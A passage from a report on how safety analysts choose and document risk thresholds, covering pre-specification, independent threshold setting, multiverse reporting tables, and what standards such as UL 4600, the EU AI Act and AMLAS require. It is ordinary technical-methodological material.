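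The reason for changing a threshold should hold regardless of how the change affects the risk estimate. The reviewer can ask whether the team would have made the same change if it had raised the estimate, and whether the team looked equally hard for mistakes that made the estimate too low. A team whose earlier corrections have both raised and lowered the estimate is more credible than one whose corrections have always lowered it.

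The record of a late change should give the old and new thresholds, the reason and its evidence, the date, and the names of the people who approved it. It should also state that they already knew the result. The analyst should then recalculate earlier versions with the new threshold and publish the results under both thresholds. In the example, the published statement could read: "The detector has not changed. The estimate is 3.3 in 10,000 if the failed state starts at 8%, as in the original analysis, and 2.5 in 10,000 if it starts at 9.2%."

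Publishing both results prevents a change of definition from being mistaken for an improvement in safety. It also lets the person who accepts the risk judge whether the reason for the change is good enough, though it does not settle which result to use.

### Pre-specification, independence and multiverse reporting

Pre-specification means fixing the thresholds before seeing any results. The medical evidence for it is strong but indirect. Holländer and colleagues got 44 false positives in 100 when they searched for a cutpoint in shuffled data, whereas a single cutpoint fixed in advance would be expected to produce about 5.

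*Associations Between Serum Bone Biomarkers in Early Breast Cancer* shows how researchers can report a pre-specified cutpoint. The researchers in this trial had already fixed a cutpoint of 70 for P1NP, a blood marker of bone formation, and used it to predict whether cancer would spread to the bones. When they tested other cutpoints, 64 fitted best. Readers can therefore see that the researchers did not choose 70 for its result, and that it was close to the best value. For two other markers, the researchers found no clear improvement on the original cutpoints.

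For a fault tree, the analyst must also fix the number of bands and the conditional values before the tests, because changing either can have the same effect as moving a threshold. Choosing an arbitrary threshold of 8% a year before the tests does not make it less arbitrary.

In independent threshold setting, people with no stake in the result choose the thresholds, preferably before they know the estimate. This removes an obvious incentive to aim for a target, but the experts may still not explain their choices. For example, British guidelines from an expert group class a woman's risk of developing breast cancer between the ages of 40 and 50 as moderate from 3% to 8% and high above 8%. Kaltoft and Dowie report in *Risk classifications interfere with preference-sensitive, decision support* that no explanation was published for these values.

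They argue that such thresholds impose the group's unstated preferences on patients. Their paper mainly argues for giving patients individual risks instead of categories. It does not compare independent groups with groups that have a stake in the result, but it does show that a group's independence cannot replace a written reason for its threshold.

Multiverse reporting presents results for every reasonable combination of choices instead of a single preferred one. The table does this for the failed threshold and the failed state's conditional value, with the other values at their original settings. The target is 2.5.

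| Failed state's conditional value | Threshold 7% | Threshold 8% | Threshold 9% | Threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| The band's average error rate | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The car meets its target in 8 of the 12 cells, but that count depends on which rows the analyst included. The pattern across the cells is more useful, because it shows that the threshold matters a great deal if the conditional value is 1 and hardly at all if it is the measured average. The reviewer should therefore ask about the conditional value first. The values in the bottom row are slightly too low, because the nominal state's value of 0.01 is still below its band's average.

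Multiverse reporting makes it difficult to hide an unfavourable result, although an analyst can still fill the table with favourable options. Unlike pre-specification, it still works when everyone already knows the data, as they usually do by the second version of a product. No study appears to have tested whether it improves safety reviewers' decisions.

### What safety-case guidance asks for

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Under safety-case guidance, developers generally choose their own threshold values but are expected to give reasons for them.

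UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. Ratiu and colleagues explain that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and that crossing the threshold means a claim in the safety case is false. The standard also requires developers to link each measurement to the product version it came from and to consider updating the indicators when the software changes. These rules would help a reviewer notice if a definition had changed between versions. But according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety.

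The European Union's AI Act similarly gives no number for the "appropriate level of accuracy" it requires of high-risk systems. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, note that providers must justify their choice of metrics in the technical documentation, and argue that they should also document how they chose the acceptance threshold. They expect the European standards now in preparation to leave such choices largely to providers.

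*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for arguments based on thresholds. It requires sensitivity and worst-case analyses, a record of how the developers selected the thresholds, and summaries of independent reviews. Developers must also declare in advance how they will combine several thresholds. These requirements cover much of what a reviewer needs, but the paper's case study, on evaluating government tenders, uses a different template, so it does not show how well this one works.

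AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components, links thresholds to consequences most clearly. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say that a performance threshold has to represent safe operation. In their example, developers start from the number of stop signs a car could acceptably miss, possibly judged against a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will encounter, how many images it will have of each, and how much distance it needs to stop. One of the resulting requirements is to detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it.

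The developers then translate these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it locates them. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must justify the 0.90 by showing that it satisfies the requirements. This check is necessary because a detector that found the sign in 92% of those images, with perfect locations and no false alarms, would score 0.92 and pass the threshold, but fail the 95% requirement.
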